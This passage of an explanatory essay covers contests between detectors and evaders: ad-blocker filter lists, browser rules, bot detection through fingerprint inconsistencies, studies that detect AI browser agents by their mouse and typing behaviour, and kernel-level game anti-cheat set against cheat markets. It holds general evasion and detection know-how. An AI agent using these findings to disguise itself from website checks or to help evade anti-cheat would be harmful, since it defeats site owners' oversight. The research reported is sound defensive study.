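Drazner and colleagues found no decline for Nano Defender, a less popular list aimed at detection scripts, perhaps because few publishers thought it worth evading. Evaders have more reason to work on a detector with more users, so it is risky to judge a new detector by how well it does while hardly anyone uses it.

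The editors' response time depends on when measurement begins. Alrizah and colleagues matched 5,284 complaints on EasyList's forum with the changes that resolved them. Editors took an average of 6.05 days to deal with a missed ad and 2.09 days to correct a mistaken block. Both averages leave out complaints that the researchers could not match to a fix, and 29% of the threads about missed ads had no reply.

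Alrizah and colleagues used archived copies of web pages to work out how long mistaken blocking lasted before anyone reported it. On more than half of the affected websites, it lasted over a month. Nobody measured the same delay for ads that got through. It is probably shorter, because a user can see an unwanted ad but may not realise that part of a page is missing.

Volunteers responded more slowly to detection scripts. *CV-INSPECTOR*, by Le, Markopoulou and Shafiq, cites a finding by Iqbal and colleagues that the lists aimed at these scripts often got a suitable rule several weeks late, and sometimes months late. Volunteers can also stop updating a list altogether. The list that Iqbal and colleagues found most effective had not been updated since November 2016.

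Automation helped a lot where the evasion followed a pattern. Some advertising networks kept generating new domains, so EasyList's community wrote programs to watch for them. Of 6,903 advertising domains that Alrizah and colleagues followed, 52% had lost their traffic three days after EasyList listed them. In 84% of those cases, the domain went on the list the same day its traffic began. The networks could still switch domains, but each was of little use.

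Adblock Plus took a similar approach in dealing with companies that specialise in getting ads past blockers. In 2018 it started a separate list of rules against them, edited by a small group of experts who did not need the wider community's agreement. Adblock Plus could send out new rules from this list every hour, compared with every four days for EasyList. Le and colleagues found that the experts updated the list 8.7 times as often as volunteers updated EasyList, while keeping it to between 400 and 500 rules in 2019.

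EasyList had accumulated mostly unused rules. When Snyder and colleagues applied it to 10,000 websites for 74 days, 90.16% of its blocking and exception rules never matched a request. Half of the rules that editors removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. Some of the unused rules may still matter on websites outside the sample or behind a login, but editors could have removed most of them without users noticing.

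A few old, general rules produced many of the matches. One from September 2010 matched 748,330 times during the study. *SST-Guard* (2026) found a similar pattern in EasyPrivacy, a related list that blocks tracking. The researchers tested it on 40,199 requests from a version of Google Analytics that sends data through a server the website chooses, which makes the tracking harder to recognise. EasyPrivacy blocked 93.5% of them, and three kinds of rule accounted for about nine-tenths of its matches. The list did well because most websites had left the standard settings alone. If Google changed those settings, the list could immediately start missing most of the requests it now blocks.

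### The owner of the browser

The extension outranks the page, but the browser outranks the extension. An extension can do only what the browser's maker allows.

Blockers had already run into this limit when a bug in Chrome hid certain connections from extensions, and advertisers used those connections to deliver ads. Le and colleagues note that the trick stopped working when Google fixed the bug. Until then, extension developers had to wait for Google, which makes much of its money from advertising.

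Ad blockers depended heavily on Google. In January 2019 Adblock Plus was active on more than 100 million devices with Chrome and about 11 million with Firefox, according to Alrizah and colleagues. That year Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions, which it later released as Manifest V3. Under the old system, an extension could inspect each request as it was made and decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a set of blocking rules in advance and Chrome applies them, with limits on their number and complexity. Manifest V3 changed what all ad blockers could do, although Google did not ban any of them, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI*.

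Google's stated reasons were security and speed, and both had some merit. A malicious extension could abuse the power to inspect and alter requests. Apple had already chosen a similar design for Safari, and Snyder and colleagues, two of whom worked for the rival browser maker Brave, agreed that it protected users from malicious extensions. But Google sells advertising, so it was also deciding how well people could block its own product.

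Developers disagree about how much the change has weakened ad blocking. The limit on the number of rules may matter less than it seems, judging by Apple's version. Safari on the iPhone accepted 50,000 rules, and EasyList's blocking and exception rules took up about 40,000 of them. Only 4,038 of those had matched anything in the study by Snyder and colleagues, so a trimmed list would have fitted easily. The limit was a bigger problem for people who read websites in languages other than English, because they needed regional lists as well. Losing the ability to judge each request as it happens is probably more serious, since a blocker needs it most when a publisher does something that no existing rule covers.

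Chrome also has its own ad filter, which since 2019 has blocked ads that break the standards of the Coalition for Better Ads, a group Google founded with advertising associations and publishers. The filter removes some of the most annoying ads for people who have never installed a blocker. It also leaves Google, the largest seller of the ads the standards cover, with most of the say over which ads are acceptable.

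Users can still switch browsers. Firefox kept the old system, so uBlock Origin works there without restrictions, and Brave applies the filter lists itself, without an extension. Storey and colleagues correctly predicted that some browser makers would support ad blocking as long as users wanted it. By 2026, though, their privilege argument applied in full only to people willing to switch.

Google also owns YouTube, which had drawn 201 complaints about missed ads on EasyList's forum by the end of 2018, more than any other website. In 2023 YouTube started disabling playback for some viewers when it detected an ad blocker, the move from state 2 to state 3. In 2024 it tested adding ads to the video on its own servers, so that both arrive in one stream. This is an attempt to return to state 1. The blocker's privilege helps little against it because there is no separate request to drop, and the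 blocker has to identify which seconds of the stream are the ad.

Most publishers have less power than YouTube to insist that visitors turn off their ad blockers. In a survey cited by Le and colleagues, about three-quarters of people said they would leave a website rather than turn off their blocker. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments at Forbes in which strict walls reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers. A news reader can often find the same story elsewhere, but many YouTube videos are available only on YouTube.

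### Ad blockers in court

A publisher can also pay the blocker, which is not one of the six moves in Storey's model. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began letting through ads that met its standards for size, placement and labelling. Small publishers could join for free, while large ones paid about 30% of the extra revenue, according to Iqbal and colleagues. The developer of uBlock Origin rejected the scheme.

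The German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo over both the blocking and the fees. In April 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Eyeo's business was not unfair competition. Gamba and colleagues write that the German courts upheld both practices, which is accurate for competition law, but the copyright question is less settled. In a separate case, Springer argued that a web page's code is a protected computer program and that an ad blocker unlawfully alters it. The Hamburg courts rejected this, but in July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly overturned their decision and sent the case back to have them examine more closely what the blocker changes. A final ruling for Springer could also affect other extensions that alter web pages.

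Storey and colleagues thought American law mostly favoured ad blockers, although hardly anyone had tested this in court. A publisher might accuse a developer of interfering with its contracts with readers, but would usually have to show that the developer knew about those contracts and meant to disrupt them. This would be difficult to show for a general-purpose blocker, but easier for a rule written for one named website, the kind editors often write when a publisher evades their list.

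They argued that copyright law would not help an American publisher much either, because blocking an ad does not copy the page. The main exception is that American law forbids people to break an effective technical lock on copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. A pop-up that covers an article until the reader turns off the blocker is probably too weak to count as an effective lock. Encryption, which was already common for audio and video in 2017, would give a publisher a stronger case.

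## Bot detection by the traces that software leaves

Bot operators control their own machines, so bot detectors have the same problem as publishers' scripts for detecting ad blockers. But a bot has to connect to the website, request pages and use them, and each step leaves traces that the website can record on its own servers.

### From a request to a score

The first traces arrive before the page loads. To open an encrypted connection, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. It then requests the page with headers, short lines of text that give details such as the browser's name and preferred language. These traces are enough to expose simple bots. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded visits from three ordinary web crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Their classifier recognised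 all three without error from either the connection details or the headers.

The page usually contains a script that collects more details, such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together these form a fingerprint, which the website uses to tell visitors apart. The script can also record behaviour, including the time between keystrokes, the path of the mouse and the way the visitor scrolls.

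*Bot detection engines* describes four systems that Cloudflare, a large supplier of bot detection, uses to examine this evidence. One compares every request with a database of known malicious fingerprints. Another uses a script to find headless browsers, which run without a visible window and usually under a program's control. The third, a machine learning model that accounts for most detections, estimates how likely the visitor is to be human. The fourth, which is optional, learns a website's normal traffic and flags requests that differ from it.

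The result is a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, 1 means the request almost certainly came from a program, 2 to 29 means it probably did, and 30 or more means it probably came from a person. A match with a known malicious fingerprint normally produces a 1. If Cloudflare has recognised automated traffic but is still working out what other traffic looks the same, the match may produce a 29, the highest score in the automated range.

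The website's owner decides what to do with the score. One owner might block every visitor who scores 1, challenge those who score between 2 and 29, and let in the rest. If the challenge is a puzzle, a capable AI agent may well solve it. Cloudflare also stores a cookie in the visitor's browser to judge a series of requests together, so one odd request is less likely to get a real person blocked. Cloudflare now retrains its machine learning model frequently, whereas earlier versions stayed the same for months or years. As a result, an owner's rule can start to catch different visitors even if the owner never edits it.

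A single trace is sometimes enough to get a browser blocked. Of the 6,936 websites that Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) could compare, 772 blocked Chromium only when it ran headless, while 14 blocked only the ordinary version.

Most of this evidence comes from the visitor's own machine, where a bot operator can change it. This includes the headers, the list of encryption methods and the details that the script collects. An internet address is harder to fake, because the website's reply has to reach the visitor, but it is not very good evidence either. Venugopalan and colleagues found that 82.54% of the requests to their trap website came from networks on public block lists, and that roughly half of those requests got past each of the two commercial detectors. They suspect that the detectors do not rely on such lists because real people use the same networks.

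Bot detectors usually score visitors on a server, so bot operators cannot test against the whole detector in private the way publishers can with an ad blocker. Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) examined eight popular fingerprinting services in *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* and found that six sent the browser's details to their own servers. The operator can study the script that collects the evidence but has to infer from the results how the service weighs it.

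### Checking whether the details fit together

Venugopalan and colleagues examined the disguises of the bots that had got past DataDome and BotD, the two commercial detectors on their trap website. Many of the disguises contained contradictions.

Bots that posed as iPhones were especially good at getting past DataDome. Real iPhones come in 12 screen resolutions, but the supposed iPhones on the trap website reported 83. Of the ten resolutions most likely to get past DataDome, nine do not exist on any iPhone.

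Location data also contained contradictions. One seller promised visitors from Europe, and 99.83% of its requests came from European IP addresses, but only 56% of the browsers had their clocks set to a European time zone. Other contradictions appeared only over time. The trap website gave each new device a cookie with a long random number, and requests with the same number sometimes reported different processor types, even though a device's processor should not change between visits.

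FP-Inconsistent is a detection method based on these observations. It groups related details, such as those about the screen, and counts how many different combinations of values each pair within a group takes in the bot traffic. A pair with far more combinations than real devices could produce probably contains invented values. A person then checks which combinations are impossible and writes rules against them. Other rules compare each request with earlier ones from the same device or address.

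| Rules added to the detector | DataDome's miss rate | BotD's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.56% | 52.93% |
| Contradictions between requests | 43.47% | 51.91% |
| Contradictions within one request | 23.96% | 29.67% |
| Both | 23.12% | 29.14% |

The rules cut the number of missed requests by nearly half, almost entirely by detecting contradictions within a single request. They also flagged 3.16% of the requests from a group of students, so a website that blocked every flagged request would turn away some real visitors.

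Checking whether a browser's details are consistent is a stronger test than checking any single detail, because an evader who changes one detail must keep it consistent with the others. The software on the trap website collected more than 30 details about each browser. Thirty details form 435 pairs, and changing one detail affects 29 of them. Many pairs are unrelated, but the evader does not know which ones the detector checks, and one impossible combination is enough to expose the bot. Venugopalan and colleagues compare evading these checks to telling "a complex lie while keeping the story always straight".

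Some commercial detectors already use this kind of check. Luo and colleagues became customers of Fingerprint, the company that makes BotD, and changed one browser detail at a time. When they changed the stated browser or operating system to a completely different one, the service gave the visit a tampering score of about 0.99 out of 1.

A consistent disguise can still work. With the new rules added, DataDome still missed 92.41% of the requests from the most successful of the 20 sellers, and BotD missed 92.93%. Each had missed 97.12% before. This seller sent only 382 requests, so it had little effect on the averages, but its results are a better guide to what a careful evader can do. Luo and colleagues also created invented visitors for their experiments that Fingerprint accepted as genuine.

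The rules' detection rate fell by less than half a percentage point on requests that the researchers had held back from the analysis. But those requests came from the same sellers, who did not know about the rules and had no reason to correct their mistakes. The test therefore shows that the rules were not tailored to particular requests, but not how long they would keep working once sellers started losing customers.

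Detectors may also have fewer details to compare in future. DataDome's *The End of Fingerprinting As We Know It* says that its own product and others found inconsistencies using hardware details that browsers exposed, and that browser makers have been adding protections against this. Some services also receive certain details only as hashes, short codes computed from the data. A hash can show that a value has changed, but not whether the value makes sense, so a server cannot use hashes to look for contradictions, as Luo and colleagues point out.

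### AI agents in ordinary browsers

An AI agent often runs in an ordinary browser on its user's own computer, so its fingerprint can be genuine and free of the contradictions that can arise when a bot pretends to be an iPhone and has to invent details.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether a website could recognise such agents anyway. The researchers ran seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, 1,000 times each on a website they had built. The agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. The researchers used the agents as shipped, without trying to disguise them.

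They then trained classifiers to identify each visitor as a person or as one of the seven agents. They scored the classifiers with F1, which falls when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly puts others in it. A perfect classifier scores 1. The score was 0.82 with browser details alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone, and 1.000 with both.

The browser details were weak because three of the agents produced the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. Even 0.82 may overstate how well agents can be told from people. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud, so no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. If a student had also run Claude for Chrome on their own laptop, the student's and the agent's fingerprints might have been identical.

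Kang and colleagues compared six agents with 30 people. To protect the participants' privacy, they had them all use one laptop belonging to the research team. Their classifier scored 0.966 at recognising people by their connection details, but it may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When they removed the details most closely tied to a particular machine or network, the score fell to 0.836.

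Behaviour distinguished the agents from people much more clearly. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, people moved the mouse along a continuous path, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once. Manus, an agent from Meta, pressed keys one at a time, but only 1.39 milliseconds apart on average. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but then pasted text with the Windows and Linux keyboard shortcut, so a consistency check could have caught it as well.

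These patterns depended heavily on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking flights. These scores include cases where the classifier confused one agent with another, so they do not measure how often it mistook an agent for a person. Adding browser details raised the scores back to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents had run in the same computing environments for every task, so browser details probably helped more here than they would on a public website.

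The two studies also differ on how particular agents behave. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and that Claude usually filled in a field in one step. Kang and colleagues, who used a different set-up for Claude and a different task, found that the agents from both companies typed one character at a time and moved the mouse between clicks. Each team could tell its own agents apart almost perfectly, but a rule from one study might fail on the agents in the other.

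A website also has to wait for behaviour to appear. The classifier that used only behaviour took about three minutes to reach its best score, and the one that used both kinds of evidence took about one minute. That may be soon enough to interrupt a purchase, but an agent sent only to read an article could have left by then.

Wang and colleagues also tested the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself to websites. The other six agents finished their tasks. This result should concern owners of small websites, but it doesn't show how well Cloudflare's full system works, because the engines behind its bot scores are part of a product for large companies.

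Wang and colleagues think the gap between agents and people may narrow as agents get better at imitating human behaviour. Nobody was trying to hide the agents they studied, so their results are probably close to the best this kind of detector can achieve.

### Perfect scores and accidental evidence

A website's existing bot detector may miss many AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to separate people from conventional bots and then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Two neural networks classified 39.1% and 34.5% of these sessions as human. A third detector, which combined many decision trees, missed 30.0%. The fourth used XGBoost, which is also based on decision trees, and missed none.

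All four detectors were trained on the same kinds of examples, none of which was an AI agent. The worst missed 39.1% of the agents, while XGBoost caught them all. Choudhary and colleagues attribute XGBoost's result to coincidence, because it had learned to treat the absence of certain behaviors, such as scrolling, as a sign of a bot, and the agents happened to lack those behaviors too. A team that had tested only XGBoost might have concluded that its existing detector could handle agents.

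The researchers fixed the problem by adding examples of agents to the training data and giving agents their own category. The retrained detectors then identified agents perfectly in all 30 runs. The researchers argue that the original detectors failed because they had only two categories, but acknowledge that a two-category detector would also catch agents if trained to count them as bots. So the examples probably mattered more than the extra category, which is mainly useful to a website that wants to treat agents differently from other bots.

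The new perfect score also depended on an incidental detail, the software used to control the browser. Choudhary and colleagues had expected to identify agents by their pauses to think between bursts of activity. They designed four measurements to capture this pattern, but none was necessary. How often the browser reported mouse movement and how much the length of clicks varied were enough. Both of these simpler measurements picked up traces of Playwright, the tool through which Claude controlled the browser. The detector had learned to recognise Playwright, which every agent in the study used.

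The human examples came from a public collection of CAPTCHA sessions, in which people used a mouse but did not type or scroll. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers removed the measurements that depended on the task. Detection stayed perfect, but this check doesn't rule out differences in how the two sets of sessions were recorded.

The detector was also less robust than it looked. It still caught every agent after the researchers removed 15 of its 17 behavioural measurements, one after another. This redundancy protects a website if one measurement stops working. But if all the measurements pick up traces of the same tool, a change to that tool could make them fail together.

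One of the measurements, used by itself, flagged every visitor, so it caught all the agents but also flagged all the people. A third of the test sessions were agents, so a third of its flags were correct. On a website where agents made up 2% of visits, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

The perfect score that Kang and colleagues reported for behaviour may also be partly accidental. Four of their six agents skipped the last exercise on the test website in all 30 of their runs, and the classifier's data included which pages a visitor had opened. The classifier could have used the missing page to tell those four agents from people, but that would not work on a website without the same exercise.

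Traces that agents leave by accident can still be useful. Most agents are not trying to hide, so a website that wants to estimate how many of its visitors are agents can use any trace that works this month. But the owner would be wrong to assume that the detector will keep scoring as well. Skyvern, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and then types the rest. This makes it easy to recognise, but its developers could change this behaviour in an ordinary update without intending to evade anyone.

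By comparison, the rule about iPhone screens depends on which phones Apple has sold. It needs an update when Apple releases a new phone, but a bot operator cannot make it false.

The owner might not notice when an accidental trace disappeared. The detector would flag fewer visitors, but it would also do so if fewer agents were visiting. One way to check in advance whether a detector would keep working is to test it on tasks, tools and agent versions that were not in its training data, as Wang and colleagues did for tasks. None of the three studies trained a detector on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one.

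## Anti-cheat software and the contest over the player's computer

Websites can score visitors on their own servers, but a game company can do only part of its detection there. Its server can reject an impossible move, such as firing a gun that has run out of bullets. But in a fast shooting game, the player's computer often has to know where opponents are before they come into view. A wallhack reads those positions from the computer's memory and shows the player opponents behind walls. An aimbot aims the gun for the player. Both can work while sending the server only what a very good honest player could have sent.

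So game companies also put a detector on the player's computer, which belongs to the person they may be trying to catch. In *Anti-Cheat* (2024), Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues at the University of Birmingham class game cheats as "man-at-the-end" attacks, meaning the attacker has the machine in front of them. Antivirus users usually cooperate with the software, whereas a cheater will help the attack succeed, according to the university's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*.

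A publisher's script for detecting ad blockers has the same problem, but the company behind a popular game has more leverage because it can require players to run its anti-cheat software. Cheat sellers also have to make their products easy to install, so they cannot ask customers to run a modified version of Windows. Microsoft decides which software gets the highest privileges on an unmodified copy.

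### From ordinary programs to the kernel

Windows runs most programs in user mode, where each has its own memory and needs permission to read another's. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has far fewer restrictions. The drivers that operate hardware usually run there as well. Software in the kernel can inspect any program in user mode or give it false information.

Before the mid-2000s, anti-cheat software worked mainly in user mode, at the same privilege level as the cheats. It checked the game's files for changes, searched running programs for known cheats, and tried to stop people from studying the game's code as it ran. These methods still stop simple cheats, but a cheat in the kernel can hide from all of them.

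Kernel-level anti-cheat dates from the mid-2000s. It let game companies block other programs from reading the game's memory and check for tampering with Windows itself. Starting with the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, Microsoft also required a digital signature on every kernel driver, which anti-cheat companies could get and cheat developers mostly could not. Cheat developers got into the kernel anyway by exploiting flaws in other companies' signed drivers. They had no reason to announce when they first did this, so it is hard to say how long the anti-cheat companies' advantage lasted. But Riot Games designed Vanguard, the anti-cheat system it released with Valorant in 2020, to address this weakness, so the advantage lasted at most about 15 years and probably much less.

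Most kernel-level systems start with the game, when a cheat may already control the kernel. In *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, Koskinas, Riot's director of anti-cheat, calls this the "Who Loads First?" problem. Riot's Vanguard driver started with Windows instead, which gave Riot a better chance of noticing that something had broken into the kernel. That advantage has partly lasted, although kernel cheats are still the most common kind in Riot's games.

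### Cheats outside the computer

Some cheaters moved the cheat to a second computer. A plug-in card reads the gaming computer's memory directly and copies it to the second machine, which the anti-cheat software cannot inspect. Koskinas lists these cards among cheaters' favourite methods of "the last 5 years". The same post gives a version of Windows from late 2025 as a requirement, so the period began in about 2020 or 2021, soon after Vanguard's release.

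Anti-cheat developers responded by looking for known cards. According to *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), the cards then began to imitate ordinary hardware, such as network cards, and the detectors began to check whether a device behaved like the hardware it identified itself as. This is much like checking whether a supposed iPhone has a screen size that Apple sells.

Many modern computers also have a component that controls which parts of memory a device may read. When Koskinas wrote his post, Riot had been using this component for about a year against high-ranked Valorant players who abused these cards. He says it makes their cards useless, but admits that some popular devices don't support the protection properly, which leaves gaps. A year is too short to tell how long this will work, but few players would pay $6,000, a price Koskinas mentions for the cards,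 to win at a free game.

Protecting memory does not stop a pixelbot, a cheat that analyses the picture on the screen and controls the mouse. A pixelbot cannot reveal an opponent behind a wall, but it can fire the instant one appears, which is often enough to win in Valorant. Some pixelbots use a separate device, which leaves less evidence on the player's computer. The game company can still examine how the player aims and reacts, but Collins and colleagues found that many aimbots already imitated natural aiming. Koskinas says pixelbots are Riot's next priority.

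### The Birmingham market study

Collins and colleagues examined the prices of cheats that evade anti-cheat software to look for the software's effect. They found 80 websites selling cheats, mostly in Europe and North America, with subscriptions from about $10 to $240 a month. The websites advertised openly, usually took card payments, and often had customer reviews.

None of the sellers publish their financial accounts, so the researchers estimated sales from each website's monthly visits, assuming that between 0.7% and 4% of visitors bought something, as is normal for online shops. Because that assumed share varies so much, the estimates range widely, from 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and from $12.8 million to $73.2 million in revenue a year.

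The estimates may be too low. Court records from a lawsuit against one seller, Veteran Cheats, showed 5,848 sales of cheats for the game Destiny 2 over 19 months, while the top of the researchers' range would have predicted 3,699. The totals also leave out free cheats, forum sales and Asian websites. In their 2025 slides, Collins and colleagues gave only the upper estimate of about 174,000 buyers.

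They then compared the defences of 11 popular shooting games, using 14 tests between September and December 2023. They wrote small programs that imitated cheats, for example by changing a game's files, and recorded whether the anti-cheat software blocked the attempt, closed the game or banned the account. For ethical reasons, they did not use commercial cheats in live games. To measure how reliably cheats worked, they followed nine sellers' status pages for 37 days.

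| Game, from strongest defence to weakest | Where the anti-cheat software runs | Average share of the time that cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 87.7% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83.3% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 73.8% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72.4% |
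| Counter-Strike 2 (tied) | User mode | 86.2% |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied) | User mode | 100% (one cheat) |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly the company's servers | 98.0% |

Kernel-level access helped a game's ranking but did not determine it. Overwatch 2 has no kernel-level protection, yet it ranked above Apex Legends and Warzone, partly because it banned people for lesser offences and required a new phone number for each new account. Warzone's software runs in the kernel but detected none of the researchers' kernel-level tests. The ranking is somewhat unfair to Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1 because the researchers did not assess detection on the companies' servers.

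Across the 11 games, the strength of the defence had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of a cheat, based on prices from 21 of the websites. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together in a straight line.) The number of players had almost no relation to the price (−0.101). Two other figures in the results, which relate price to a game's age and to the number of cheats on sale, are mathematically incompatible with the 0.948, probably because their signs are wrong.

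The evidence that stronger defences make cheats less reliable is weaker. Overall, cheats worked less of the time against stronger defences, with a correlation of −0.765, but this comes from the games at the top and bottom of the table. Among the six games in the middle, cheats generally worked more of the time against stronger defences. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked for the whole 37 days, according to its seller, so a customer who chose well could have cheated at Valorant throughout.

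The price result does not prove that better defences caused higher prices, since 11 games is a small sample and players of some games may be willing to pay more. But the status pages support a causal explanation. After one update to The Finals, half of the cheats the researchers were tracking stopped working within a day. A few days later, another update took five cheats offline for two to seven days. After such updates, sellers have to pay developers to repair the cheats, and they lose sales in the meantime.

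### Why price is a better measure than bans

Game companies often publish the number of accounts they have banned, but a change in that number can have several causes. If a company bans 10,000 accounts in March and 20,000 in April, its detector may have improved, more people may have cheated, or the same people may have kept opening new accounts. A fall in bans could mean that cheaters had given up or that the detector had stopped finding them. Some companies also delay bans to hide what gave the cheater away, so a month's total may reflect earlier cheating.

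AI coding agents have made ban counts even harder to interpret. Koskinas writes that more people now make their own cheats with AI, and that Riot bans so many users of simple AI-written pixelbots that he left them out of his chart of monthly bans. Including them would have raised the total because bad cheats had become easier to make, even if Vanguard were no better at catching good ones.

The price of cheats reflects those that the detector misses, which ban counts leave out. Customers will not keep paying for a cheat that gets them banned, so sellers have to charge enough to cover the cost of keeping it working. Price is therefore a direct measure of whether a detector has made evasion too expensive for most people. Outsiders can also collect prices without the game company's help.

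But researchers would need to know the number of buyers as well as the price to tell whether an update had reduced cheating. The Birmingham prices also predate much of the recent improvement in coding agents, which may have made some cheats cheaper to develop.

### Vanguard's record

Riot has the best evidence that a defender can make progress against cheaters. In The Verge's *Valorant is winning the war against PC gaming cheaters* (2024), Koskinas said that Riot was seeing fewer cheats that try to run on the player's machine because they had become "too much of a chore" to develop. He later put cheating at under 1% of ranked Valorant games, according to Slashdot's *How Riot Games is Fighting the War Against Video Game Hackers*. In his more recent post, he put it at about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across Valorant and League of Legends, another Riot game.

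That is a low rate, but if cheaters were spread evenly, someone who played 100 ranked matches would still have about a 50% chance of meeting at least one. The figure covers only cheaters whom Riot eventually caught, and Riot has published nothing that would let an outsider estimate how many it missed.

Koskinas also reports which cheats people were using when Riot banned them. Cheats that run as ordinary programs and insert themselves into the game would account for less than about 10% of the affected matches. This is good evidence that Vanguard has made the older methods unattractive, at least to people who get caught. Kernel cheats are still the largest group, which fits what he told The Verge only if the total has fallen.

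The Birmingham study provides independent support. Valorant had the strongest defence in the tests, and cheats for it worked for the smallest share of the time. But the study did not measure how many matches had cheaters in them. There is also no before-and-after comparison for Valorant, because it has had Vanguard since its release.

Kernel access also explains only part of the result. Riot bans computers as well as accounts, uses its servers to look for suspicious play, and has had people undercover in cheat-development communities for years. Some of these infiltrators gave away information about Riot's anti-cheat system to gain the cheat developers' trust.

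Cheats for Valorant have remained on sale. The Birmingham researchers followed 17 of them, compared with 11 for Counter-Strike 2, which had a much weaker defence. Selling cheats is legal in most countries, though not in South Korea or China, so companies elsewhere have mostly sued for copyright infringement. Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, won $6.7 million from one seller and successfully sued others. At the time of the study, only one of the sellers it had sued still offered a Destiny 2 cheat, but all still sold cheats for other games. The lawsuits probably helped Bungie more than they reduced cheating overall.

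Riot is also finding more new cheats than before, many with only one user. It tries to keep up by watching for the ways cheats get into the kernel, because these are far fewer than the cheats themselves. This approach should work well against many similar AI-written cheats, but it is less effective against hardware that never enters the kernel.

### What honest players give up

*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) compares types of anti-cheat software on privacy and performance as well as detection. Software in the kernel could read almost anything on the computer, including files unrelated to the game. Many anti-cheat systems also record the serial numbers of a computer's parts to stop banned players from returning with new accounts.

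Vanguard met a strong backlash over privacy and security when it first appeared. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Dorner, 2024) compares kernel-level anti-cheat with rootkits, malware that hides deep inside an operating system. The comparison is fair with regard to access, but a company with that access does not necessarily collect everything it could. Koskinas says Vanguard's startup check uses a locally stored list of flawed drivers and needs no server connection. But players cannot easily verify what a kernel driver does, so most have to trust the company.

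Anti-cheat software has a mixed effect on security. Collins and colleagues found that Vanguard disables part of Windows' protection against kernel changes so that it can install a trap for cheats in the kernel. They still rate anti-cheat systems among the best software defences, and say that a computer is almost never as secure as when someone is playing Fortnite on it.

A bug in kernel code can also crash the whole computer, while a bug in user mode normally crashes only one program. In September 2026 a Windows update made Battlefield 6 crash seconds after it started. TechSpot's *Latest Windows 11 update is crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) reports that some players suspected a conflict with Javelin, the anti-cheat software from the game's publisher, EA. Nobody had confirmed this, and another Windows update had crashed several games a month earlier, so Javelin may not have been at fault.

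Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer that went on sale in June 2026 at $1,049, runs most games but not Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty, because their kernel-level anti-cheat needs Windows. This keeps every Steam Machine owner out of those games, whether or not they would cheat. Homola (2026), in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, argues that game companies have in effect built a wall around Windows that benefits Microsoft.

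### Microsoft's plans for the kernel

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software runs in the kernel, took down 8.5 million Windows machines. By November, Microsoft was working on a way for antivirus products to run outside the kernel (Warren, 2024, *Microsoft’s new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident*). In June 2025, Microsoft promised security companies a private preview in July (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

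The new system became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Windows monitors events such as file changes and reports them to the security product, which runs in user mode and can block them. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use the system by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike in early 2027. But Microsoft has not forced security companies out of the kernel, and a CrowdStrike executive described the system as an addition to its own kernel-level protection.

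A cheater may have tampered with Windows, so anti-cheat software first needs evidence that Windows is intact. Xbox's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) describes security features that anti-cheat companies can use for this, including hardware-backed proof that a computer started in a trusted state.

Riot Games had not planned to wait for such features, and its *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* defends using the kernel by arguing that every anti-cheat method trades convenience for effectiveness. Riot has since worked with Microsoft on a tamper-resistant record of the drivers loaded since startup. Players whose computers have this record and several other protections switched on can now choose to have Vanguard's driver start with the game instead of with Windows. About 35% of players already met the requirements when Koskinas announced the option, and their share was growing by one or two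 percentage points a month. The option shortens the time the driver spends in the kernel but doesn't reduce its access during a game.

Microsoft is also testing a single pass-or-fail security check that any app can request, and plans to release it generally in 2027 (*A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection*, 2026). Battle.net, the program through which players launch Overwatch 2 and other Blizzard games, is among the early testers. According to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026), none of the testers has announced plans to lock out computers that fail. If they did, Microsoft would have much the same influence over who can play as Google has over what an ad blocker can do in Chrome. Microsoft plans to make the requirements stricter over time, so a computer that passes today might later fail even if its owner has changed nothing.

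## How fast each side learns and responds

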